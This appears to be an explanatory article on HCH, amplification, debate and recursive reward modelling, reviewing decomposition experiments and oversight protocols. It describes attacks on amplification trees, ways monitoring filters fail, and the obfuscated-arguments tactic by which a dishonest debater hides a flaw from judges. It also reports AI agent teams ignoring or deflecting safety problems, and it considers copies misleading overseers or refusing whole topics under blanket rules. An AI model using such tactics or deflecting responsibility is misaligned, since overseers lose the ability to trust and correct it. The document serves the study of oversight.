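He does propose testing whether simple questions are safe by having people try to write ones that are attacks. Ten people who each write a question every 30 seconds would produce about 2 million in a year. He expects their questions to be attacks ten to 1,000 times as often as random ones, so a year of their work would be equivalent to testing between 20 million and 2 billion random questions. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed researcher, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

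That is a comfortable margin for one researcher, but not for a big tree. If one random question in 33 million were an attack, a test of 100 million questions would have a 5% chance of finding none, and a tree that handled 1.1 billion questions of the same kind would encounter about 33 attacks.

#### Arguments that survive inspection

An argument can be a more serious threat than a phrase, because the tree eventually has to judge whether the argument is right. Again the copies could divide the work, with each deciding only whether some conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b]. They could then review a record of how they reached their verdict. A misleading argument would have to convince them, make the review look sound, do the same for the review of the review, and so on.

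If such an argument exists, no number of rounds will protect the tree from it. Christiano finds it hard to think of a plausible example, and he isn't certain that such a well-supported argument should be called misleading. But a false belief that all the copies share could easily survive every review, because each reviewer would hold it too.

H also can't break some judgments into smaller questions. Someone considering a thought experiment about torture may panic and give an irrational answer without being able to say why. If the tree relies on her intuitions, an attacker can try to make the result depend on an unreliable one.

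### What small inputs cost

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano says that a human who must respond to inputs of any complexity will probably behave badly on some of them. He would therefore show H only inputs from a set small enough that she can handle all of them reasonably, but rich enough that the tree remains universal, meaning it knows whatever any comparably complex computation knows. He concedes that the tree then loses any knowledge or skill that H can use only on larger inputs.

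The tree loses some of its human's knowledge of a language when it splits a translation into small pieces. A woman who has spoken French for 20 years can tell that a sentence is sarcastic when she reads the whole thing. If each copy of her sees only two or three words, none of them can tell, and the translation gets worse. As the pieces get smaller, Christiano expects the system to end up knowing no French and only being able to recommend a dictionary. He describes this as replacing the original human with one who can respond only to the billion most common questions.

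He would accept that loss if enough copies of this limited person can still work out how to learn from the world, including from people who do speak French. The billion answers would then form a small core from which a large enough tree could build any kind of reasoning. If amplification works well, he gives about a 50% chance that it will use a core that researchers understand and a 50% chance that it will use a messy one learned from people. People could at least inspect a core of a billion answers, which would take about 4,200 person-years at 30 seconds per answer.

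Limits on message length offer less protection against persuasion than they might seem to. Converting someone to a new worldview is much harder in 280 characters than in a book, but a critic of HCH pointed out that the short message only has to get the reader to ask for more.

The group can also do something harmful while every copy stays safe. For instance, an attacker could get the copies to simulate a dangerous program one cell at a time. Christiano came to accept that splitting up inputs can't provide security by itself, though he still thought the basic approach plausible. In *Prize for probable problems*, he lists obstacles that might completely defeat his approach, including the possibility that security amplification is impossible.

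The tree can go wrong even without an attacker. One copy of H might ask what the user wants and receive a description of the user's values. Another might then ask which action is best by those values. Each question is harmless on its own, but together they start a search for whatever scores highest on an imperfect description, which is the danger Christiano set out to avoid. H has to know enough theory to recognise this pattern, and Christiano thinks researchers still need to develop much of that theory.

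### Ideas that are good at spreading

In a large enough tree, the ideas that spread are the ones people readily repeat, which may have nothing to do with whether they are true. A copy who reads a striking claim may repeat it in her answer, and the copy above may put it into questions for nine other branches. If each reader passes an idea on to 1.1 others on average, it reaches nearly 14,000 new readers at the 100th step. If each passes it on to only 0.9 others, it has almost certainly died out by then.

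HCH places no limit on how long selection among ideas can continue. In a tree of 10¹⁰⁰ people, that selection could be far stronger than the natural selection that produced humans. Christiano worries that it could produce patterns that act like agents with goals of their own, even though each copy passing them on means well.

One writer on HCH argues that a pattern lasts only if people restore it after small changes, and that a string of flashing lights would be very bad at this. So the patterns that last are more likely to be exaggerations of ordinary human habits than the brainwashing text that cousin_it feared. Suppose each copy who is asked how careful to be recommends slightly more care than the question suggested. After enough levels, every copy would ask for further review instead of answering the question.

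### Filtered-HCH

Christiano responds by using HCH to check HCH. The system keeps a full record of the questions, subquestions and answers in a computation and passes it to a filter. The filter uses a second tree to find the best argument that something in the record has gone wrong, then decides, given that argument, whether to reject the answer. It does this three times and takes the majority decision. If the majority is for rejection, the system returns a symbol that means "no answer". Filtered-HCH applies the same check to the answers to subquestions.

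A reader asked how the filter was better than telling the people in the tree to be careful. One advantage is that the filter has the whole record and treats it as an untrusted document, while a copy in the original tree sees only her own small part and trusts her helpers' replies. Another is that the filter only has to answer yes or no, so its members don't need to agree on which of many good plans to follow.

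Suppose that a computation with a budget of N human steps goes bad with probability ε, and that checking it takes a budget of kN. If the danger grows in proportion to the budget, each check fails with probability kε. When the three checks fail independently, the majority fails with probability

3(kε)² − 2(kε)³ ≈ 3k²ε²

If k is 10 and ε is one in a million, a single check fails once in 100,000 times, and the majority fails three times in ten billion. But if ε is 1%, a single check fails 10% of the time and the majority fails 2.8% of the time, so the filter is less reliable than the computation it checks. For k = 10, the filter is more reliable than the computation only when ε is below about one in 300.

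Independence is again the doubtful assumption. All three checkers are copies of H reading the same record, so an idea in it that has already persuaded thousands of copies could persuade them too. If the record has a 90% chance of fooling each checker, it fools the majority 97% of the time. Christiano hopes universality will solve this. An idea that spreads by deceiving people must in some sense contain the knowledge of how the deception works, and a universal filter would have that knowledge too. He also hopes that when every copy sees only safe inputs, anything malicious will be confined to a part of the computation small enough for a modest tree to inspect.

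Nobody has proved either claim, or that k stays constant as computations grow. A harmful pattern may spread as a virus does, without any reasoning that the filter could detect. Shah followed the arithmetic but said he didn't understand the part about inputs that reliably cause failure. He asked for a concrete example of malicious optimization running on top of well-behaved humans.

### Caution and capability

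A filter can also reject good answers. If it wrongly blocks one good answer in 1,000, a computation that needs 1,000 good answers has only a 37% chance of finishing without a wrongful block. H can ask again, but hard problems need unusual ideas, and those probably look suspicious most often.

The developer could also give H strict rules. Some supporters of amplification would have the copies reply that they can't safely answer any question about politics or about decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. A critic objected that HCH would then give people no help with moral and social progress, and would leave them to face clever opponents alone whenever a dispute depended on decision theory. A ban on political questions could even exclude the choice between two transit systems, since that choice is political.

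Without rules, the developer depends on H's character, and her behaviour in ordinary life may be a poor guide to what her copies will do. Another critic compares HCH to giving a person a trillion dollars. She may keep all her values and still do things she would never have considered before. Someone who never misleads her friends might mislead the people running the tree if she thought it would prevent a disaster. A rulebook helps only if M learns to follow it even when H would have an unusually good reason to break it, and the training data may contain no such case.

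Christiano noted the trade-off between a guarded human and a capable system in 2016, but left open whether a prudent person could achieve both goals.

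## What have trials of splitting up problems found?

People working in short turns have solved few of the problems that researchers gave them. Groups of language-model calls have done much better, especially on work that divides into independent pieces, but they often do worse than a single model when each step depends on the one before. All of these trials are far smaller than HCH, and they differ in who decides how to split the problem, which affects how much we can learn from them about HCH.

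### Programmers in ten-minute turns

The early trials with people came mainly from Ought, a research organisation that was testing what it called factored cognition. This means solving a complex problem by splitting it into self-contained tasks, which people can do without knowing the larger problem. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a trial from late 2018 in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both some mathematical insight and a working program. One puzzle is to find the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers.

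Each programmer had ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone new. The chain ended when a programmer found the right answer, which the website could check automatically.

The players started 40 puzzles and solved four. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The players worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, so four is a poor result. But the work was spread very unevenly across the puzzles, and 15 had chains of five people or fewer. Goldhaber and Evans didn't run a rigorous comparison, so they conclude only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than one person. Wentworth cited the experiment in his attack on HCH.

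Reading took up much of the time. One participant sometimes opened a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried and suggested no clear next step. A few times, reading it took the whole ten-minute turn, which is Zhu's hopeless case. The same participant made the most progress when the notes contained a small, separate job that needed no understanding of the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

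Mistakes were also hard to find in ten minutes, because a player often had to understand both the puzzle and the program. In the longest chain, 41 players worked on one puzzle, and a single wrong line of code remained at the end. On another puzzle, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by only 0.00000001, which still counted as a failure.

Some players adapted by labelling their notes so that others could see what to skip, and a few spent their turns tidying the document and listing next steps. But most players took part in only a few puzzles, so they had little chance to get better at this.

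A relay would count as iteration in Ought's taxonomy of amplification methods, in which each person receives the problem and the previous partial answer. HCH uses recursion instead, so a programmer in HCH could have asked one copy for the prime test and asked others to check the code line by line.

Even a tree of real people can't reproduce how HCH handles time. If a worker's clock stops while her helpers work, she can keep thinking and so get more than her allotted time. If someone else takes over when the replies arrive, any thoughts the first worker didn't write down are lost. Ought preferred to switch workers, as long as they could leave notes.

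### Judging an argument one step at a time

In 2019 Ought moved from chains to trees, in which each person sees only one subtask. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested whether people can judge an argument that none of them reads in full.

An expert read a film review and made a claim about it, such as that the film took a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure either that the claim was true or that it was false. The expert then built a case for the claim from subclaims and short quotations from the review, and a different expert added quotations that counted against each step. Judges rated individual steps without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. Some decided whether the claim followed from the subclaims, and others decided whether a subclaim followed from its quotations. The system accepted the claim only if every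 step passed.

The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw a claim without any argument were only guessing. With a two-level argument, the system accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. With a one-level argument, in which quotations supported the claim directly, it was right 65% of the time.

These figures are less impressive than they look. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so Ought had to choose how to combine their ratings and how high the combined rating had to be for a step to pass. It made these choices separately for each depth after seeing the data. With a different setting, two-level accuracy fell to 59%. Ought says its results don't show a significant difference between one level and two, so the trial provides no real evidence that deeper trees judge better.

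The mistakes are more informative. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the quotations used to support it, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, and one of the characters was a college graduate. Anyone who read the whole review could work this out, but the evidence was scattered, and the expert who argued against the claim could quote only 200 characters.

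Ought examined nine false claims that the system accepted. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. True claims failed for a related reason, since a reviewer can make it clear over two paragraphs that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence. Christiano expects the same kind of loss when a tree splits up a translation.

The judges in this trial couldn't ask anything, whereas a judge in HCH could have asked how old the activists were and had other copies search the review. But they had help that HCH doesn't provide, because someone who had read everything chose the pieces for them. The experts were also Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment, and Ought told them to pick claims that suited a two-level argument.

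### Early language models

Language models made much larger trials practical. In 2021, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise books by summarising short sections, then summarising the summaries. The splitting was mechanical, because the researchers could cut up any book in the same way.

EleutherAI, an open research group, gave GPT-3 arithmetic problems with brackets inside brackets. Working step by step, the model solved 66% of problems with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. When it had to answer immediately, it solved 15%, 4% and less than 2%. Splitting the problems into steps helped at every depth, but errors still built up.

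Ought itself turned to models for questions about scientific papers. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe a procedure in which a developer splits a task into a few model calls, runs them on papers with known answers, and looks for the call that caused each failure. The developer then splits that step further or rewrites its instructions, and tries again. On papers kept aside for testing, accuracy rose substantially over simpler methods:

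- from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo in a medical trial
- from 53% to 70% at judging whether participants had kept to their treatment
- from 38% to 69% at answering questions about language-processing research

The developer relied on an answer key to find out which splits worked. H has no such key for the questions HCH is supposed to answer, although she could practise on questions that have one.

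Combining the answers to subquestions was also difficult. Reppert and colleagues cite earlier work in which models got about 40% of compound questions wrong even though they had answered every subquestion correctly. They also expected that, without better tools for building such systems, training on results alone would "eventually crush" methods that supervise each step.

### Work that divides into independent pieces

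Among recent systems, the one in Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's *Recursive Language Models* comes closest to strong HCH's use of pointers. A language model normally has to read its whole prompt. In this system, the prompt is stored in a programming environment, and the main model receives only the prompt's length, a short extract and instructions for accessing the rest. The model writes programs that search the text, split it up and send the pieces to fresh model calls. Those calls return their answers to the environment, so the main model can also use results that are too long for it to read.

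The researchers used GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the helpers. They varied how many levels of helpers the system could use. The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per question in brackets.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Text stored outside, no helpers | Up to one level of helpers | Up to two levels | Up to three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find matching pairs among all the entries in a list | 0.1 ($0.16) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 58.0 ($0.33) | 65.5 ($0.33) | 76.0 ($0.39) |
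| Classify nearly every entry and combine the results | 44.0 ($0.14) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 56.5 ($1.10) | 58.0 ($0.51) |
| Combine facts from a collection of 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 ($0.44) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 92.0 ($0.55) | 92.0 ($0.51) |
| Answer questions about a large body of code | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.18) | 62.0 ($0.11) | 66.0 ($0.15) | 58.0 ($0.15) |

Helpers made the biggest difference on the pairs task, where the model has to understand every entry and then compare it with the others. The tree scored 76.0 at 39 cents a question, while Claude Code, the best of the ordinary coding agents, scored 6.5 at $2.99.

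On the document and code tasks, storing the text outside the prompt produced most of the gain, and helpers added little. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 with the documents saved as files, slightly more than any of the trees.

Deeper trees also need reliable members. Qwen3-Coder, which made more programming errors, scored 48.0 on classifying entries with one level of helpers, 26.0 with two and 32.0 with three. Its score on the code questions fell from 66.0 without helpers to 44.0 with three levels. A helper that has its own helpers must write programs to use them, and each faulty program can make the answer above it wrong. GPT-5 was probably above the threshold of reliability that reliability amplification requires, and Qwen3-Coder below it.

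These trees are shallow, and the main model is stronger than its helpers, whereas everyone in HCH is a copy of the same person. The main model can also work through many rounds of programming before it answers. But as in HCH, it decides for itself what to ask, and no single call has to read everything.

#### Teams against one agent

Extra model calls cost money, and a rival could spend the same money on letting one model work for longer. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared the two options using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested a single agent, meaning a model that repeatedly takes an action and reads the result, against four kinds of team with up to four agents:

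- Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- Agents in a centralised team get their tasks from a coordinator, which collects the results.
- Agents in a decentralised team discuss the problem until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its agents can also talk to each other.

Every design had the same instructions, tools and total step limit, so a single agent could take more steps than any one member of a team.

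| Task | One agent's success rate | Relative change with a team, from worst design to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Tasks on a computer's command line | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

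Averaged over all tasks and designs, teams did about as well as single agents. On the financial tasks, though, a centralised team succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 34.9% for a single agent that had to search each source in turn. In the team, one agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at how the business operated, and a coordinator then combined their findings.

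Kim and colleagues also report that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is a loose rule at best, since on the financial tasks OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone and 79% with a coordinator.

The equal limit on steps makes this a harder test than amplification has to pass. For training to make progress, Amp(M) only has to beat a single call to M, even if M could have done as well with more time. The equal-step comparison matters more for performance competitiveness, because a rival can give its model more time.

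Even with equal limits, the teams used different numbers of tokens. Kim and colleagues estimated that coordination took between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent used. In the web-development tasks of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight, and total use kept rising as the groups grew. Amplification could in principle avoid most of this extra token use after training, since the finished model answers without a team.

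### Work in which each step depends on the last

The Minecraft tasks show how an easy job can fail when it is split up badly. To make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in the right places and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did any necessary work, and the messages between them used up much of the budget. Over all the planning tasks, the success rate fell from 56.8% with a single agent to 28.2% with a centralised team.

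This is weak evidence of a limit on HCH. Nobody in HCH has to ask for help, so the top copy could make the wall herself, and an unlimited tree wouldn't run out of budget. However, she would have to recognise that the job wasn't worth splitting. On a longer sequential task, such as a year of scientific research, she couldn't do the work alone.

#### A million steps without an error

Splitting a sequential task can work extremely well when somebody already knows the procedure. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of disks one at a time from one peg to another, using a third peg for storage, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Reasoning models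 that had to write out the whole solution in one go usually failed beyond five or six disks.

In MAKER, each model call makes only one move. It receives the previous move, the current position and a fixed procedure, and returns the next move and the new position. Several calls work on each move separately, until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, the chance of completing s moves without an error is

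1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)ˢ

If one call in 1,000 is wrong, the chance of a perfect solution is less than one in 10⁴⁵⁵ without voting and 99.9% when the winning answer must lead by three votes. The lead only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks need few extra votes.

This works because the pieces are so small. Two calls will usually agree when each makes one move, but would almost never produce exactly the same list if each made 10,000 moves. The paper's formulas imply that, at the same error rate, pieces that long would make the whole solution more than 10,000 times as expensive.

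Meyerson and colleagues set k to three, so the puzzle took more than three million calls. They chose GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length, and estimated that it would cost thousands of dollars less than the other commercial models they considered. It solved the puzzle without an error.

The theory of voting assumes that calls make mistakes independently, and this was mostly true. In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move went wrong both times. But in the full solution, some moves had more errors than chance would explain. The system reduced these errors by throwing away any answer that was very long or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. One move still needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers that the paper prints for that move, the model had read one of the stacks upside down.

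MAKER is a chain rather than a tree, and its calls have the same role as the copies of H who simulate a Turing machine in the proofs about weak HCH. Each call follows a rule it was given, which is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise, then make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk, and repeat. A few lines of ordinary code could do the same. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle partly for this reason, because they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, separately from whether they can think of one. Their result is encouraging for the reliability of a large tree, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's challenge, since his copies have to come up with the method themselves.

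### Choosing how to split

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab ran a test that comes closer to this difficulty. They gave GPT-5.2 long reasoning problems, each made of smaller problems that depend on one another. GPT-5.2 worked first alone, then with one level of helpers, and then with the same helpers and advice on how to split the problems. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | With helpers | With helpers and advice |
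|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| All subjects | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

In chess and logic, the model did very well with helpers even without advice. In mathematics and computer science, using helpers made it far worse, but advice more than made up for the loss. The model and its helpers were the same with and without advice, so the difference came from how they divided up the work. The mathematics problems could be split well, but the model mostly failed to find good splits on its own.

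This is encouraging for HCH in one way. Hubinger points out that a developer can train H to split up problems well, and here a page of advice was enough to raise the mathematics score from 5.6% to 32.0%. But the people who wrote the advice knew that each problem consisted of smaller ones, and nobody can assure H that the same is true of an open scientific question.

Other results in *Recursive Language Models* also suggest that models can learn to split problems. GPT-5 split the task of classifying entries better when its instructions included examples of earlier runs, even runs unrelated to the task. The first attempt at a split affected the final score, although the model often recovered from a bad one. A small model with 8 billion parameters improved by a median of 28% on the four main tasks after training on 1,000 recorded runs from unrelated subjects.

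#### A tree that chooses its own splits

A smaller experiment by Meyerson and colleagues looks more like HCH than their million-step puzzle does. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to multiply two five-digit or two six-digit numbers. For each problem, several calls proposed ways to divide it into two simpler problems, and other calls voted on the proposals. The system split each of those problems in the same way, down to a fixed depth, and then voted on how to combine the answers.

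As the researchers required more votes, accuracy rose to 100% for five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit ones, well above a single call's accuracy. The model chose how to split the problem, each call received only its own part, and the tree had several levels. But standard ways to break up a multiplication were surely in the model's training data. The experiment therefore shows that a tree can reliably choose a familiar split, but it is much weaker evidence that a tree could invent a new one.

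### Work that is hard to check

Nearly all of these tasks have answers that somebody can check. That is convenient for researchers, and it can also help the system, which can reject a failed attempt and try again. It doesn't guarantee that a team will do better, though. Programmers can test whether a software fault has gone, yet every kind of team that Kim and colleagues tried was slightly worse than one agent at fixing faults. (The smaller differences may be noise, because each setup attempted only 20 faults.)

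Splitting up a problem brings another danger when no test settles the right answer. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave agents conflicting goals and looked at which ones they favoured. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told that a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

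No program could meet both goals. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people. Even a program that treated nobody unnecessarily would then have cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents knew about both goals and had to decide how much of each to give up.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. The manager divided the program into eight parts, and the programmers had no direct contact with one another. The researchers ran each setup about 30 times.

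With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points less of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program did. Among 28 patients with sepsis, that means missing about 16 more. The gap was about 35 points with two other recent models and five points or less with two weaker ones. But on a different task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, so the gap doesn't always grow as models improve.

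These figures don't measure skill. A program that misses more cases also costs less, so a team could have written a competent program but chosen a worse trade-off. Splitting the work changed whose job it was to make that choice. Agents in teams were less likely to test how safe the finished program was. When they noticed a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's responsibility. They mostly did their own parts as instructed.

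Ought's taxonomy describes the same danger in a tree of people. The whole computation can go wrong even if each person does her best with what she can see and makes no mistake that anyone in her position would notice. As a remedy, Ought suggested a command that gives a person a pointer to the entire tree of questions and answers, so that she can send helpers to inspect it.

The results for the AI teams suggest what such an inspection needs. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the researchers told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote safety requirements for the whole program and gave them to everyone, and one programmer, who was allowed to change any part of the program, had to make sure the finished version met them.

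A manager with eight helpers who can't talk to each other has the same shape as the top two levels of an HCH tree, but part of the remedy would be harder to use in HCH. The agent in charge of safety could run the whole program and read any file because the program was small. If the tree had produced something too large for one person to examine in an hour, a copy of H with the same job would have to divide up the inspection, and the reviewers in this study give little reason to expect that to work well. The written requirements would be easier to carry over, since each copy could pass them down with her questions.

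## Do current oversight methods still depend on HCH being capable?

Imitative amplification needs HCH to be capable because HCH is the endpoint of its training. The main alternatives have different endpoints, but they also rely on people to judge work that no single person can take in, so they share some of HCH's problems.

How serious this is depends on why HCH would fail. Some questions split into parts that people could handle, but nobody in the tree thinks of the right split. GPT-5.2 had this difficulty with mathematics until researchers gave it advice on dividing the problems. A method in which an AI model looks for the split may succeed on these questions. Other questions may have no split that people could follow, and the method would fail on those.

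### Judging results with AI help

In recursive reward modelling, people judge results instead of showing a model how to produce them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from a simpler method, in which a user rates an agent's behaviour and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings. The agent learns by trial and error to earn high ratings. When a task is too hard for the user to rate alone, agents already trained on easier tasks help with the rating.

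One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so one helper summarises the plot, another checks the grammar, and others report on the characters and the prose. The user combines these reports into a rating. Each helper learned its job earlier, in the same way.

Here people have to split up the evaluation, and Leike and colleagues say the split must be exhaustive. If no helper checks whether the ending makes sense, the agent can earn full marks with a nonsensical one. They suggest having one agent list things to assess and another look for omissions. They reproduce an Atari experiment that shows the possible effect of a gap in evaluation. When an agent learned from a reward model that no longer received corrections, its predicted score kept rising while its real score plummeted. They leave open whether helpers' mistakes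 grow from one round to the next.

Leike and colleagues call their method an instance of iterated amplification, but by Hubinger's account its limit is a tree of people and models rather than HCH. The tree is like max-HCH's, except that its models maximise a learned reward. The method might still work if HCH were weak, because people who couldn't write a good novel together might still recognise one, as long as they can divide up the judging.

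This relies on evaluation being easier than production, which isn't always true. If the answer is just "yes" or "no", checking it can be as hard as finding it. In such cases, Leike and colleagues would have the agent also explain its answer, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce.

### Debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates debate with an example in which an AI coder writes a large change to a program, an AI reviewer checks it, and a human judges between them. The reviewer objects that a function returns the wrong value. The coder traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes only the step where the program calls a library. The coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library, so the judge only has to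 check which version it runs.

Beth Barnes, who ran early debate experiments at OpenAI, compared debate with amplification in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). In debate, a person has two models each propose an answer and criticise the other's, instead of handing every subtask to a trained model. In a tree of questions with ten levels, the debate follows a single path, so it visits ten questions instead of 1.1 billion. This matters because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an argument that an AI can check quickly may be far too long to write out in a form that people can judge.

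The debaters also choose where to look. Hugh might never think to ask about the library version, but he can check it once a debater brings it up. So debate can work when HCH fails because nobody asked a good question. But it still needs steps that a person can judge. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate research involving Anthropic, describes the hope that every answer people rely on will rest on something a human fully understood. If an expert's judgment doesn't break down into such steps, both HCH and debate fail.

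#### Arguments with a hidden flaw

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics problems, with human judges who didn't know the answers. Dishonest debaters did well at first by being evasive or ambiguous, so the researchers changed the rules to stop them. They then found a tactic they couldn't stop, which Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*.

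A dishonest debater picks a claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. She argues that the claim supports her answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After several rounds she has a long, plausible argument with a flaw somewhere, and neither debater knows where. Her opponent can only say that there must be a mistake, which a dishonest debater could also say about a long argument that is sound.

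Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two large primes. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X. A standard test shows that the number does have factors, so one of the claims is false. To say which, the honest debater would have to know roughly where a factor lies, and repeating this would factor the number. (They don't expect this example to fool anyone in practice, because a judge could learn that testing for primes is easy and finding factors is hard. In their physics debates they found no such giveaway.)

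Checking steps at random doesn't help much when a single flaw can make an argument fail. If the argument has 1,000 steps, a judge who checks ten has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. The odds are much better if the argument is robust. If it would fail only when 200 of its steps were wrong, a judge who checks ten steps of a failed argument has about an 89% chance of finding a wrong one.

An ideal HCH wouldn't have this problem because it has unlimited people, who could check all 1,000 steps or try every possible factor of RSA-2048. A trained model has limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people may be able to trust only arguments that are small relative to the computation used in training, or robust enough to survive a few errors. They think this limits amplification as well as debate. So even if HCH were extremely capable, neither method would necessarily be able to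 use that capability.

Human experts face a related problem. Barnes and Christiano believe that experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out one honest argument about the physics problems, they had reached about 30 claims with less than half the tree finished. At the bottom of the tree, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which they considered too much to ask.

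#### Probabilities instead of objections

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the second debater an easier job. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into a few subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim. She gains or loses depending on how far off his probability seems to be. The protocol measures this against Bob's own later estimates, except in the last round, when it uses a human's judgment.

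Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is only ten points too low. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his estimate is off by at most one point, so she gains almost nothing from the trick. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep Alice's average gain from such tricks small, using computing power comparable to hers.

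Unfortunately, Bob can treat an honest argument the same way. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the culprit. He is only ten points out on any subclaim, but by his account the conclusion is certainly false. An honest Alice therefore has a guarantee of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that

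chance of reversing the conclusion ≤ ρ × largest error on any subclaim

for some fairly small number ρ. Here ρ is 10. The paper's example of a more stable argument is that a drug works because two-thirds of the studies say so. To overturn the majority, Bob would have to doubt a quarter of the favourable studies, which means being 25 points out on each, so ρ is 4.

Long chains of reasoning are still difficult. In a debate with d levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. If a proof has 1,024 steps, all of them necessary, and is split in half ten times, ρ is 2 at each level and the guaranteed reward is only 1/2,048. Bob needs more computing power to keep Alice's unfair gains below that amount. The protocol takes less work than checking the whole argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims in each round. But Bob also needs more computation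 when there are more subclaims, because one factor in the amount he needs is 64 with two subclaims and about a billion with ten.

The July 2026 version of the paper also corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

Bob can win against an unstable argument whether or not it is right. The protocol therefore protects people from false arguments by rejecting some true ones, which reduces its capability. In a discussion of the paper, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it solved the examples that she and Christiano had started with. The difficulty in those examples was telling fragile honest arguments from dishonest ones. She acknowledged that their debaters might have found more stable arguments if they had used more independent lines of evidence.

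Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate and co-wrote the prover-estimator paper, was also dissatisfied. "We don't have a good solution to this problem," he told 80,000 Hours in a June 2026 interview. He added that current models manage only a couple of turns of argument before their accuracy decays, so researchers can learn little from experiments with them about the long debates a much stronger model could have.

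### Judging hypotheses

Amplification and debate both struggle when a model knows something only from training on an enormous amount of data, such as the language that no copy of H speaks. Christiano proposed having people judge hypotheses about the data instead. Barnes explained a simplified version and called it imitative generalisation.

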